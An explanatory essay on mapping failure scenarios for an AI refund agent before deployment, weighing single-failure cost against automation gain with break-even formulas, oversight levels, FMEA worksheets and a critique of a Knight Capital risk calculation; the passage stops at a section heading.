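# Mapping edge cases before an AI system is deployed: weighing the cost of one failure against the gain from automation

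## What the method is and the terms it uses

Edge-case mapping is a way of deciding, before an AI system goes into use, how closely people need to supervise it. The builders list the ways the system could go wrong, judge how much harm each failure would do if it happened once, and weigh that harm against what they gain by letting the system work unattended. They then decide which parts of the work a person must check. The method borrows heavily from safety engineering, which developed around missiles, chemical plants and aircraft. Today it applies most naturally to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act as well as write, by sending messages, changing records or moving money.

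One example is an invented online shop that wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message and the order record, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund and for how much, pays any refund, and replies to the customer. It can also close a customer's account on request. The job is realistic. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

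The agent could fail in several ways. It could pay the wrong amount, such as $400 for a $40 kettle. It could pay the right amount to the wrong recipient because two order numbers differ by one digit. It could disclose another customer's address and purchases in its reply. It could close an account when the owner only wanted to cancel an order. It could also misread one line of the returns policy and apply the misreading to every request, affecting thousands before anyone checks.

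### The five steps

1. Describe the task and its limits: what the agent may read, what it may do, how much it may pay, and which requests fall outside its job. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200, the $400 kettle drops off the list before anyone has to worry about it.
2. List the failure scenarios. The five above are a start, and a real list would be longer.
3. Rate the severity and the reversibility of one occurrence of each.
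4. Compare that with the automation gain (G), which is what the shop saves each time the agent does the task in place of a clerk. For the comparison the shop has to put severity in the same unit, usually money, as a single-failure cost (C). It also needs the failure rate (p), the chance that one run of the task ends in that failure, and a short break-even formula connects the three.
5. Set an oversight level, meaning how far a person is involved, and test again with that arrangement in place. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten returns policy sends the shop back to the beginning.

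Step 3 deliberately leaves out likelihood. Before launch, the shop can estimate what a leaked address would cost it in notifications, compensation and perhaps a fine, but it knows much less about whether the leak will happen once in ten thousand requests or once in a million. Rating severity separately keeps the uncertainty about likelihood from obscuring the severity estimate.

Step 2 assumes that people can foresee failures. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that a failure may have been foreseeable even if nobody anticipated it, though developers often say otherwise afterwards. They worked through a seemingly harmless app that recommends hiking trails and found that it might send people into ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions. They doubt they would have thought of these problems without a systematic procedure.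 Their position paper has only one worked example, so it makes the idea plausible but doesn't show what share of later failures a list would include. They also report that developers of machine-learning software seldom do this kind of analysis because they lack the time and expertise.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the question

The usual measure of an AI system is its accuracy, the share of test tasks it gets right, which counts all failures equally. Suppose the shop tries two versions of its agent on 10,000 past requests and each gets 9,900 right, so both are 99% accurate. Version A's 100 mistakes are all overpayments of about $5, for a total of about $500. Version B makes 99 of the same mistakes and once sends a customer's home address to a person who has been harassing her. If the shop puts the cost of that disclosure at $20,000 (many people would put it higher), Version B's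 errors cost about forty times as much as Version A's.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two imaginary file-management agents, each 80% accurate. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to rebuild.

They later measured severity separately from accuracy for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Part of the testing used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. A language model read the transcripts and marked violations of four rules, covering unauthorised changes, transaction amounts, identity checks and attempts by customers to persuade the agent to bypass policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across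 all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. These results are somewhat encouraging for the refund agent, but the desk had only 26 usable tasks, so they are better evidence of which failures are common than of how often a severe one occurs.

Even a measure that includes severity can hide differences in severity. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the product from 1, with a low-severity violation weighted 0.25 and a high-severity one 1.0. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a severe one in 1% of tasks. On this scale, a severe violation is at most four times as bad as a minor one, whereas the shop's leaked address was four thousand times as bad as its $5 overpayment.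 Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The five-step method goes further and rates each kind of failure separately.

### The basic terms

An *edge case* is an unusual situation that the system's designers or tests may not have covered. For the refund agent, one example is a customer who paid half with a gift card, returned one of three items and has since changed banks. OpenAI mentions simpler cases, such as a user who leaves out information or asks an unexpected question, and advises builders to write instructions for them in advance.

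A *failure scenario* is a described sequence in which the system does the wrong thing and someone or something is harmed. People often confuse it with an edge case, which is only an unusual situation that the agent may handle correctly. Failures can also happen in ordinary situations. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. A list of only edge cases would therefore miss failures on ordinary requests.

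*Hazard* has a looser and a stricter sense. *System Safety*, an entry in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, quotes the US military's safety standard, which defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an ..." causing injury, damage or loss. In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it more strictly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. They count as a loss anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, including a leaked record or a ruined reputation as well as an injury. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control, unlike the wind or the location of the nearest city.

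For the shop, a reply containing another customer's data is a hazard in this sense. Whether it leads to a loss depends on whether an indifferent stranger or the harasser opens the message, which the shop can't control. The agent's ability to pay out money is not a hazard, because paying is its job. Leveson and Thomas rule out "aircraft in flight" for the same reason.

*Severity* is how bad the outcome is if the failure happens once, regardless of how likely it is. *Reversibility* is whether an action can be undone, how fast, and at what cost. The shop can reopen a closed account in a minute if it kept the data. It can ask for a misdirected refund back but may not get it. If it has disclosed an address to a stranger, it cannot undo the disclosure. Reversibility also depends on what other people have done in the meantime. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from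 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that books a meeting wrongly, and can simply rebook it, with one that has already emailed people outside the organisation.

A *correlated failure* is many failures at once from one shared cause, which makes the phrase "if it happens once" hard to apply. One refund that is $15 too high because the agent misread a policy is hardly worth listing. But the agent reads the same policy for every customer, and if it misreads it for 4,000 of them, the shop loses $60,000. The shop should therefore rate the misreading as one event and count all the refunds that follow from it. Clerks can also make the same mistake together, if someone sends round a faulty memo, but there is a fair chance that one of them will query it. IMDA describes a related problem, in which an invented stock figure early in a task leads later steps to order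 far too much or too little. That error spreads within a single task, whereas a correlated failure repeats across otherwise unrelated tasks.

### Four levels of oversight

How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone notices it before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the shop.

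| Level | What the person does | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each refund, reply and account change |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and can take over at any time | The agent looks up orders and answers questions; a clerk releases every payment |
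| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent pays small refunds; a clerk handles large ones and account closures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions afterwards | The agent pays everything; a manager reads a sample of last week's cases |

IMDA adapted these levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as something developers choose. A very capable agent can work under close supervision, and the shop could run the same software at any of the four levels.

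The level of automation can also differ between the agent's tasks. A check only helps against failures that pass through it. A clerk who releases every payment but never sees the agent's replies will catch some wrong amounts but no disclosures. A $100 review threshold stops the $400 kettle payment but lets through all 4,000 of the $15 overpayments. This is the practical reason for listing failures before choosing a level. The level can also change with experience. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

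### Where the listing methods come from

The methods for step 2 are much older than the AI systems. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a worksheet method for recording how each part can fail and with what effect. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a page from Australia's national science agency, traces it to a US military procedure of 1949; Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s. Fault trees work in the other direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. According to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived them in 1962, and Boeing then used them on the Minuteman nuclear missile. At about the same time, the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team applies guide words ("more", "less", "none") to a design and asks what would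 follow from each deviation. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of ICI's safety adviser, credits the first HAZOP to Ken Gee, a production manager who spent three days a week for four months on the design of a phenol plant. ICI kept the method largely to itself until 1974, when the first outside course filled up shortly after the Flixborough chemical-plant disaster, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) came out of Nancy Leveson's work in the 2000s. It looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in the way a system is controlled, so it covers accidents in which no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a ferry service in Washington state that came to a halt because rental cars would not drive off the boats. The cars had an anti-theft device that, as designed, disabled them if they moved with the engine off.

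All of these methods began in other industries, so their record there only partly applies to software that reads a customer's letter and decides what to do about it. Several kinds of evidence help show how well they and the rest of the method work for AI. Theory shows what follows from a given cost, gain and failure rate, but those figures must come from elsewhere. Comparative trials, in which analysts apply different listing methods to the same system, show how much each method finds and whether two teams find the same things. Tests of AI systems can measure common failures, but rare ones are hard to measure this way. Experiments on human reviewers measure the catch rate (d), which is the share of failures that a reviewer notices and stops before harm is done. The value of every approval step in the table depends on this rate. Case reports of failures after launch can be compared with what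 the builders had foreseen, but they cover only the failures that somebody made public.

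## The arithmetic of one failure against the gain from automation

The comparison in step 4 needs little more than multiplication. A failure with rate p and single-failure cost C loses the shop pC per run on average, so letting the agent work alone pays as long as that is less than the automation gain:

pC < G

Clerks cause failures too. If a clerk makes the same mistake at rate h, the shop was already losing hC per request before it had an agent, and only the extra failures count against automation:

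(p − h)C < G

Engineers made similar comparisons long before language models. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a strategy called economic allocation, in which designers give a function to a person whenever automating it would cost more than hiring an operator. The break-even rule adds the cost of failures to that comparison. Inagaki's objection to fixed allocations also applies here. People tire and do worse under time pressure, so h may be much higher at the end of a long shift than in the morning.

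### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose a clerk checks each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The check costs r per case and stops a share d of the failures, and stopping one costs nothing beyond the check itself. A reviewed run then costs r + (1 − d)pC, where an unreviewed run costs pC. The shop pays r and saves dpC, so review is worth having when

p > r / (dC)

Review also eats into the gain. Compared with a clerk who does the whole job and never errs, reviewed automation pays while

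p < (G − r) / ((1 − d)C)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for review, in different symbols, for software that reads fields from financial documents. From this it concludes that using a single confidence threshold for every field is generally wrong, because fields differ in what an error costs, what a check costs and how well reviewers check them.

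Suppose the refund agent's only possible failure is disclosing a customer's address, which the shop valued at $20,000. Suppose also that the agent saves $4 per request (G), a check costs $1.50 (r), reviewers stop 80% of disclosures (d = 0.8), and clerks never make this mistake (h = 0). Review prevents $16,000 of the expected loss per failure, so it becomes worthwhile at a failure rate of 1.50 ÷ 16,000, or 1 in 10,667 requests. It leaves $4,000 of expected loss per failure and reduces the saving to $2.50 per request, so reviewed automation costs more than using clerks above 2.50 ÷ 4,000, or 1 in 1,600. The agent should work alone below the lower rate and with review between the two rates, and the shop should leave the task to people above the higher rate. The table gives the net gain per request over a clerk at three failure rates.

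| Failure rate | Agent alone | Agent with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $3.60 | $2.42 | Agent alone |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.00 | $1.70 | Agent with review |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$16.00 | −$1.50 | Clerk |

If the shop decides that $20,000 was far too low and raises C tenfold, both boundaries move by a factor of ten.

| | C = $20,000 | C = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Below 1 in 10,667 | Below 1 in 106,667 |
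| Agent with review | 1 in 10,667 to 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 106,667 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Clerk | Above 1 in 1,600 | Above 1 in 16,000 |

At the lower price, an agent that leaks an address once in 10,000 requests falls just inside the review band. At the higher price, the shop shouldn't use it for this task, even with review.

Assuming that clerks make no mistakes biases the result against the agent. If clerks leaked an address once in 10,000 requests, reviewed automation would pay off up to an agent leak rate of about 1 in 889. The leak rate at which review becomes worthwhile would not change, because it depends only on comparing the agent with and without review.

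Review is the best choice at some failure rate only if r is less than dG, a condition that doesn't depend on C. For the shop, dG is $3.20, so a $1.50 check qualifies. If reviewers caught only 30% of disclosures, dG would be $1.20 and the check would never be the best choice, however much a disclosure cost. The best choice would then switch directly from the agent alone to a clerk at a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. When reviewers catch too few failures to meet the condition, the severity of a failure is a reason to keep the task with people rather than to add review.

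### What one price and one catch rate leave out

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. Suppose the shop's reviewers wrongly stop 2% of good decisions, and each false alarm costs $10 in delay and a second message. That adds 20 cents to every check and narrows the review band at both ends, to between 1 in 9,412 and 1 in 1,739.

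The result is also sensitive to d. If reviewers catch 60% of disclosures instead of 80%, reviewed automation breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 3,200, half the previous rate. *READY or Not* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in 496 policies for deciding which cases a business agent handles and which it passes to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the policies met the reliability target only by sending every case to a person. A builder who guesses d without looking at experiments on real reviewers may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether automation is worthwhile.

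The cost of a check, r, also varies with the reviewers' workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who have other work waiting, so each extra minute of checking also delays everything behind it in the queue. A check that costs $1.50 on a quiet day costs more in the week after Christmas, when refund requests pile up.

For small payments, the price of a check can be reason enough not to make it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examined fraud detection on a system where software agents make tiny payments, with a median of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per human review, one check costs 143 times the median payment, and running the detector over the test traffic cost $138 to protect $18. In the formula, r/(dC) is then far above 1, which no failure rate can reach. The paper concludes that it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, but not to review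 each of its payments. Detection broke even at a median payment of about five cents, so this problem doesn't arise for the shop's $40 kettle.

Examining the agent is also the right response to a correlated failure, for which the per-run formula works badly. The $60,000 lost to the misread returns policy far exceeds the $16,000 gain from the same 4,000 requests, and checking them all at $1.50 each would cost $6,000. A manager could instead spend $100 worth of time reviewing the agent's interpretation of the policy before launch. If that review had a 50% chance of exposing a misreading, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a misreading exceeded 1 in 300.

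The formula also leaves out volume, although total losses grow with it. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) starts from a limit on expected losses per year. In its worked example, a firm can handle up to about 411 cases a day within the limit without any checks, and up to about 921 with its current reviewers. At 1,644 cases a day it would have to stop 75% of failures, which would take 1,451 reviews a day. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when reviewers can't review every case, the cheapest policy gives them the cases with the largest expected saving and stops when the saving reaches zero. The shop might start with requests from customers whose order numbers are nearly identical.

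### Comparing the errors of people and machines

Handling refunds includes a detection task, spotting fraudulent requests, in which a clerk and an agent can each err in two ways. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine for tasks of this kind. It needs the rate of misses and the rate of false alarms for each of them, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability that there is anything to detect. Written with costs alone, the quantity to compare is

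(prior × miss rate × cost of a miss) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

and the job goes to whichever has the lower total.

Suppose 1% of refund requests are fraudulent. The clerk misses 30% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers, while the AI agent misses only 10% but wrongly refuses 4%. A missed fraud costs $60 and a wrongful refusal $25. The clerk's errors then cost about 43 cents per request and the agent's $1.05, so the clerk should do the screening even though the agent catches more fraud. If fraud rises to 10% of requests and the error rates stay the same, the clerk's errors cost about $2.03 per request and the agent's $1.50, so the agent should do the screening.

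The criterion is fairer than a rule that assumes a perfect clerk, but it needs more data: four error rates and a prior, all measured on the same kind of case. A shortage of such data limits the criterion. Similarly, Inagaki reports that Sheridan later said using a well-known 1951 list of what people and machines each do better requires context-specific data, which are mostly unavailable.

### Splitting the expected loss into three parts

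Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the level of automation into the formula directly. They write the expected loss per decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The first factor is the probability of a failure, the second is the probability that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, where A runs from 0 to 1, and the third is the average severity once harm occurs. For an agent whose every decision goes past a reviewer, these correspond to p, 1 − d and C. Srivastava and Sah show that if a failed output causes harm exactly when it takes effect, the second factor equals the chance that a failed output takes effect. Builders can influence that chance directly through approval steps, override controls and faster detection. Separating the factors is useful because it shows that the shop can spend money on making the agent fail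 less often or on making its failures less likely to take effect.

For the best level of automation they add the direct cost of running the system and the cost of oversight to the expected loss, and look for the level at which the total stops falling:

(change in running cost) + (change in oversight cost) + P(F) × E[S | H] × (change in P(H | F, A)) = 0

Each change is for one small step up in automation. The first two terms are normally negative, because more automation saves labour, and the third is positive. The builders should keep automating until the next step would add as much in expected harm as it saves.

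This finds the minimum only if the curves have the right shape. Srivastava and Sah assume that all three are convex, meaning that each further step of automation adds at least as much harm as the step before and saves no more. They leave the true shape of the harm curve open and mention that it could be logistic, an S-shaped curve that isn't convex in its upper half. It could also be a straight line. In the shop's simple model, every unreviewed request adds the same expected loss, so the total cost is a straight line and the best choice is to review either every request or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for actions that are independent of each other. When it lets errors spread through other unreviewed actions, a middle level can become the best one. In its low-stakes example, where the expected harm per action is a third of the review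 cost, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. The shop has only four oversight levels to choose from, so it can work out the total cost at each and take the lowest without using calculus.

The worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average harm of $50,000 per failure. Review cuts the share of failures that get through from 85% to 15%, which lowers the expected loss from $1,275,000 a month to $225,000. Review costs $100,000 a month, so on these invented figures it is well worth paying for. But the example leaves out what automation saves, so it can't show whether the lender should automate at all. Reviewed automation still costs $325 per application in checks and losses, and unless the system saves more than that, a careful human underwriter would be cheaper.

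### What Knight Capital can and cannot show

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the decomposition with a failure at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC, the US market regulator, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers in an automated order router and missed the eighth. On 1 August a reused setting activated old code on that server, and that code could no longer detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, which took it to "the edge of bankruptcy" (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The router was conventional software with no machine learning,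 but the case is relevant here because the router acted faster than anyone could check.

Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million. They set the automation level at 0.9 and assume a maximum exposure of $500 million, so that $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the probability of failure. They conclude that P(F) was about 0.98, which they describe as "near-certain failure risk in the deployment process".

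That inference doesn't work. The left side of the formula should be an expected loss, averaged over all of Knight's software releases, including those where nothing went wrong. The calculation instead uses the loss from the one disastrous release. By the same reasoning, a family whose house had burned down could conclude that it had been almost certain to burn. Estimating a failure rate requires the number of releases as well as the number of disasters, and a firm with a 98% chance of losing $440 million at each release wouldn't have survived many releases.

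The other inputs are no more reliable. The $500 million is an assumed maximum, but the formula requires an average. The 0.9 is the automation level, mistakenly used in place of the probability that a failure leads to harm. Replacing $440 million with the SEC's figure of $460 million in the same calculation gives an impossible probability of 1.02.

The error carries over into the two alternatives they compare. They suppose that better testing would have cut P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1 and the expected loss by 90%. If the true rate was one failure in a thousand releases, a rate of 0.1 would have been a hundred times higher. In their other scenario, more oversight cuts the expected loss by 83%. That figure doesn't depend on P(F), but it is only their assumed fall in the chance of harm, from 0.9 to 0.15, expressed as a percentage.

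They describe the extra oversight as including a five-minute halt. Such a halt would mostly have reduced the harm, with little effect on whether it happened. If the loss built up evenly (a simplification), Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and five minutes would have cost about $50 million. So severity also depends on automation, a possibility Srivastava and Sah list among their open questions.

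Knight's $460 million loss is good evidence about severity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which works out how insurers might price the risks of AI agents, includes it among 31 public events used to check the scale of possible losses. The paper states that these events don't show how often such losses occur.

A more basic assumption in the decomposition is that P(F) does not depend on A. Srivastava and Sah defend it by noting that one team often builds and tests the model before another decides how to deploy it. But they also acknowledge that highly automated systems may attract more testing, or may meet more unusual cases because they handle more volume, and that at Knight the automation itself may have discouraged careful testing. The SEC's findings are consistent with the last possibility but do not prove it. Knight had no written procedure for releasing code to this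 router and no second technician checking the release, although other groups in the firm had written procedures.

The assumption is weaker still for an agent that works in several steps, because an uncorrected mistake at the second step becomes the starting point for the third. The shop can address this by estimating separate failure rates, p₁ for the agent working alone and p₂ for the agent working while someone checks its work. Review is then worth having when p₁C exceeds r + (1 − d)p₂C. This requires estimating two rare rates instead of one, and even one is hard to estimate.

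### Expected value or severity first

The calculations so far multiply harm by probability and take an average. People have long disagreed about whether this is right when the harm is irreversible or ruinous.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that handles 50,000 requests has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one failure. If each failure costs $20,000, the shop can absorb the expected five, which total $100,000 against a gain of $200,000. But suppose a failure that happens once in 2 million requests would cost $2 million and close the shop. Then pC is $1, which is well under the $4 gain and too low to justify a $1.50 review. By the formula, letting the agent work alone is still the better choice. Yet at 50,000 requests a year, the shop has about a 22% chance of closing within ten years. An average over many runs is a poor guide to this risk, because a shop that closes can't make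 up the loss in later runs.

People who put severity first conclude that some failures should limit automation however unlikely they are. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval scheme that sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, without considering probability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further, arguing that neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for preventing irreversible harm by removing the agent's ability to cause it. The shop's figures support this. If 1 in 10,000 requests fails, reviewers who catch 80% of failures reduce the chance of at least one getting through in 50,000 requests from 99.3% to 63%. Review therefore greatly reduces the expected cost of failures, but the remaining risk is still high if even one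 failure is unacceptable.

Severity alone can't rank systems, because almost any system has some conceivable catastrophe. An AI refund agent could disclose an address that leads to a murder, but so could the clerk it would replace or a courier's delivery label. A rule based only on the worst conceivable outcome would rank all three equally.

The same argument appears in the literature on the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against dangers before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out several versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version covers "serious or irreversible damage" and asks for cost-effective measures, while the 1998 Wingspread version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that supporters of the principle tend to neglect the wider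 effects of precaution, including the risks it creates. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, throw away large benefits or create new uncertain risks. It grants that doing so is tempting when nobody can put a probability on the worst case, and mentions AI as a possible example. For the shop, leaving refunds to clerks means continuing to accept their mistakes and delays.

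Some of the disagreement is about C. *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, argues that ordinary expected-value reasoning already recommends great caution when a mistake could be permanent and there is no hurry. The bill for the failure may be $2 million, but if the shop closes, the owner also loses years of future income and everyone loses their job. If the owner values all that at $10 million, pC becomes $5, and under the formula the agent can no longer work alone, though it can still work with review. This answers the objection as long as someone can name the larger figure and has a trustworthy estimate of p. For ruinous failures, there is usually no such estimate, because tests before launch can rarely measure rates as low as one in 2 million.

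That seems to me decisive, and it favours a limited severity-first rule. Where a loss is ruinous or irreversible and p is little better than a guess, severity should cap the agent's freedom, and the break-even formula can be used to choose among the arrangements under the cap. The cap should rest on a credible worst case so that it doesn't apply to everything. An outcome is credible if someone can describe, step by step, how the agent could bring it about with the tools and permissions it actually has, without relying on a string of unrelated coincidences. For example, an agent with access to every customer's record can send an address to the wrong person in one step, so that outcome is credible. A murder that follows from the disclosure depends on a good deal more, so it isn't credible unless the shop knows that some of its customers are hiding from someone.

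### Lowering the cost of a failure

Making C smaller is often better than arguing about p. The $200 limit in the payment software does this for wrong payments. With C at $200 and the other figures unchanged, the agent can work alone at a failure rate of up to 1 in 107, instead of 1 in 10,667. The shop can check the higher rate with a modest number of test requests, whereas checking the lower one would take tens of thousands. The cap should apply to daily totals as well as single payments, because a daily limit would also limit the losses from the misread returns policy.

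A cap works only if something enforces it. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring tool relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. While they looked for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old code on those as well. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed that system without checking whether others could also send wrong orders. Announcing the settlement with the SEC (2013), enforcement official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the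 component malfunctions" and what would limit the harm. A broker can answer both questions without knowing how often the component fails.

### Harms without a price, and harms to other people

Some harms are hard to put in dollars. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* keeps each kind of harm on its own scale, chosen by whoever deploys the agent, and separates the reversible part from the irreversible part. The shop could set one limit for money lost and another for addresses disclosed. This avoids an arbitrary exchange rate between the two, but the shop still has to decide how many disclosures are too many, which takes much the same kind of judgement.

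The owner can also solve the formula for the cost of a disclosure instead of estimating it. If the shop's best estimate is one disclosure in 20,000 requests, review is worth having once a disclosure costs more than $37,500, and automation with review is worthwhile until a disclosure costs $250,000. The owner then only has to decide whether sending a woman's address to the man harassing her is worse than losing $37,500, which most people would find easy.

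The formula also doesn't distinguish who gains from who is harmed. The shop collects the $4, while the woman whose address it disclosed may have to move house. If C includes only the shop's own bill for notifications, compensation and fines, the shop can be right about its profits and still expose her to a risk she never agreed to. At Knight, too, outsiders bore some of the losses. The firm's orders moved share prices, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, although others got better ones.

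Insurance can widen the gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* separates the expected loss from the part a policyholder can claim, which deductibles and policy limits reduce. Leaving the premium aside, a policy that paid everything above the first $5,000 of a disclosure would cut the shop's own C to $5,000 and raise the highest disclosure rate at which the agent could work alone from 1 in 10,667 to 1 in 2,667. Four times as many customers could then have their addresses disclosed before the shop found it worth paying someone to check. To protect customers, C has to include their losses, whether or not the shop would have to pay for them.

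## Listing failures part by part with worksheets, guide words and fault trees

The break-even calculations cover only the failures someone has listed, and the refund agent's first five came from common sense. FMEA, guide-word studies and fault trees are ways of examining the system part by part to find failures that common sense misses.

### Filling in an FMEA worksheet

The car industry has some of the most detailed rules for an FMEA, which can cover the parts of a product or the steps of a job. AIAG, a North American car-industry group, and its German counterpart, VDA, set out seven steps in a joint handbook announced in June 2019 (AIAG, 2019). The outline here follows *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), a summary from VDA's quality centre, and uses the refund agent as its example.

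1. The team settles what the analysis covers. The shop includes the agent, the payment software and the clerks who take over difficult requests, and leaves out the warehouse.
2. It draws the parts and the connections between them.
3. It writes down what each part should do. The payment software should pay the approved amount, once, to the card the customer used.
4. For each of these functions, it names the ways of going wrong (the failure modes), then traces the effects of each one and its causes.
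5. It rates the risk of each failure.
6. It chooses improvements, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and checks afterwards whether they worked.
7. It records the results and reports them to managers and customers.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the team is examining. For example, opening the wrong order is a failure mode of the agent's first step and a cause of the disclosure in its reply. The team has to pick one place in the chain for each worksheet row, or it will list the same problem three times.

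Step 4 is harder for software than for machinery. Manufacturers know from experience how a valve fails, but *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for nuclear plant controls, reports that the failure modes of software are generally unknown. Teams have to rely on the experience of software experts.

In step 5 the team gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity runs from 1 for an effect nobody notices to 10 for one that endangers a person without warning. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is higher when the failure is harder to detect, so 10 means the present checks will almost certainly miss it. Severity, occurrence and detection correspond roughly to C, p and 1 − d in the break-even formula.

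It's easy to count the same factor in two ratings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, bases its severity ratings on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the failure before it does harm. A team that copied those ratings into a worksheet with a separate detection rating would count detection twice. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgements without empirical validation.

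The table shows four rows from the shop's worksheet. They cover a first version of the system, in which clerks release payments above a set amount but never see the agent's replies. The ratings are the sort of guesses a small team might make in an afternoon.

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent opens a stranger's order | Customer mistypes one digit of the order number | Reply discloses the stranger's address | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
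| Model | Agent misreads the returns policy | One line of the policy has two readings | Shop overpays 4,000 customers by $15 each | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Tool call | Agent pays the same refund twice | Payment software responds too slowly and the agent tries again | Shop loses up to $200 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 |
| Human handover | Clerk approves a doubtful request | Agent's summary leaves out the reason for doubt | Shop pays a fraudulent refund | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

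Writing down the causes makes some remedies obvious. The shop can take the order number from the customer's login instead of from the message. It can give each refund a reference number that the payment software accepts only once. A handover form with a required field for the agent's doubts would help with the fourth row. A manager can review the agent's interpretation of the policy before launch.

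All of these lower the occurrence or detection rating. Severity seldom changes, because catching a failure more often doesn't make it less harmful when it gets through. Barsalou's example of an exception is a university planning new housing, where high renovation costs had a severity of 7. The planners switched to rooms with layouts that were easy to change, and the severity fell to 3. The $200 limit in the shop's payment software is also a design change that lowers severity.

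### Multiplying the ratings, and what replaced it

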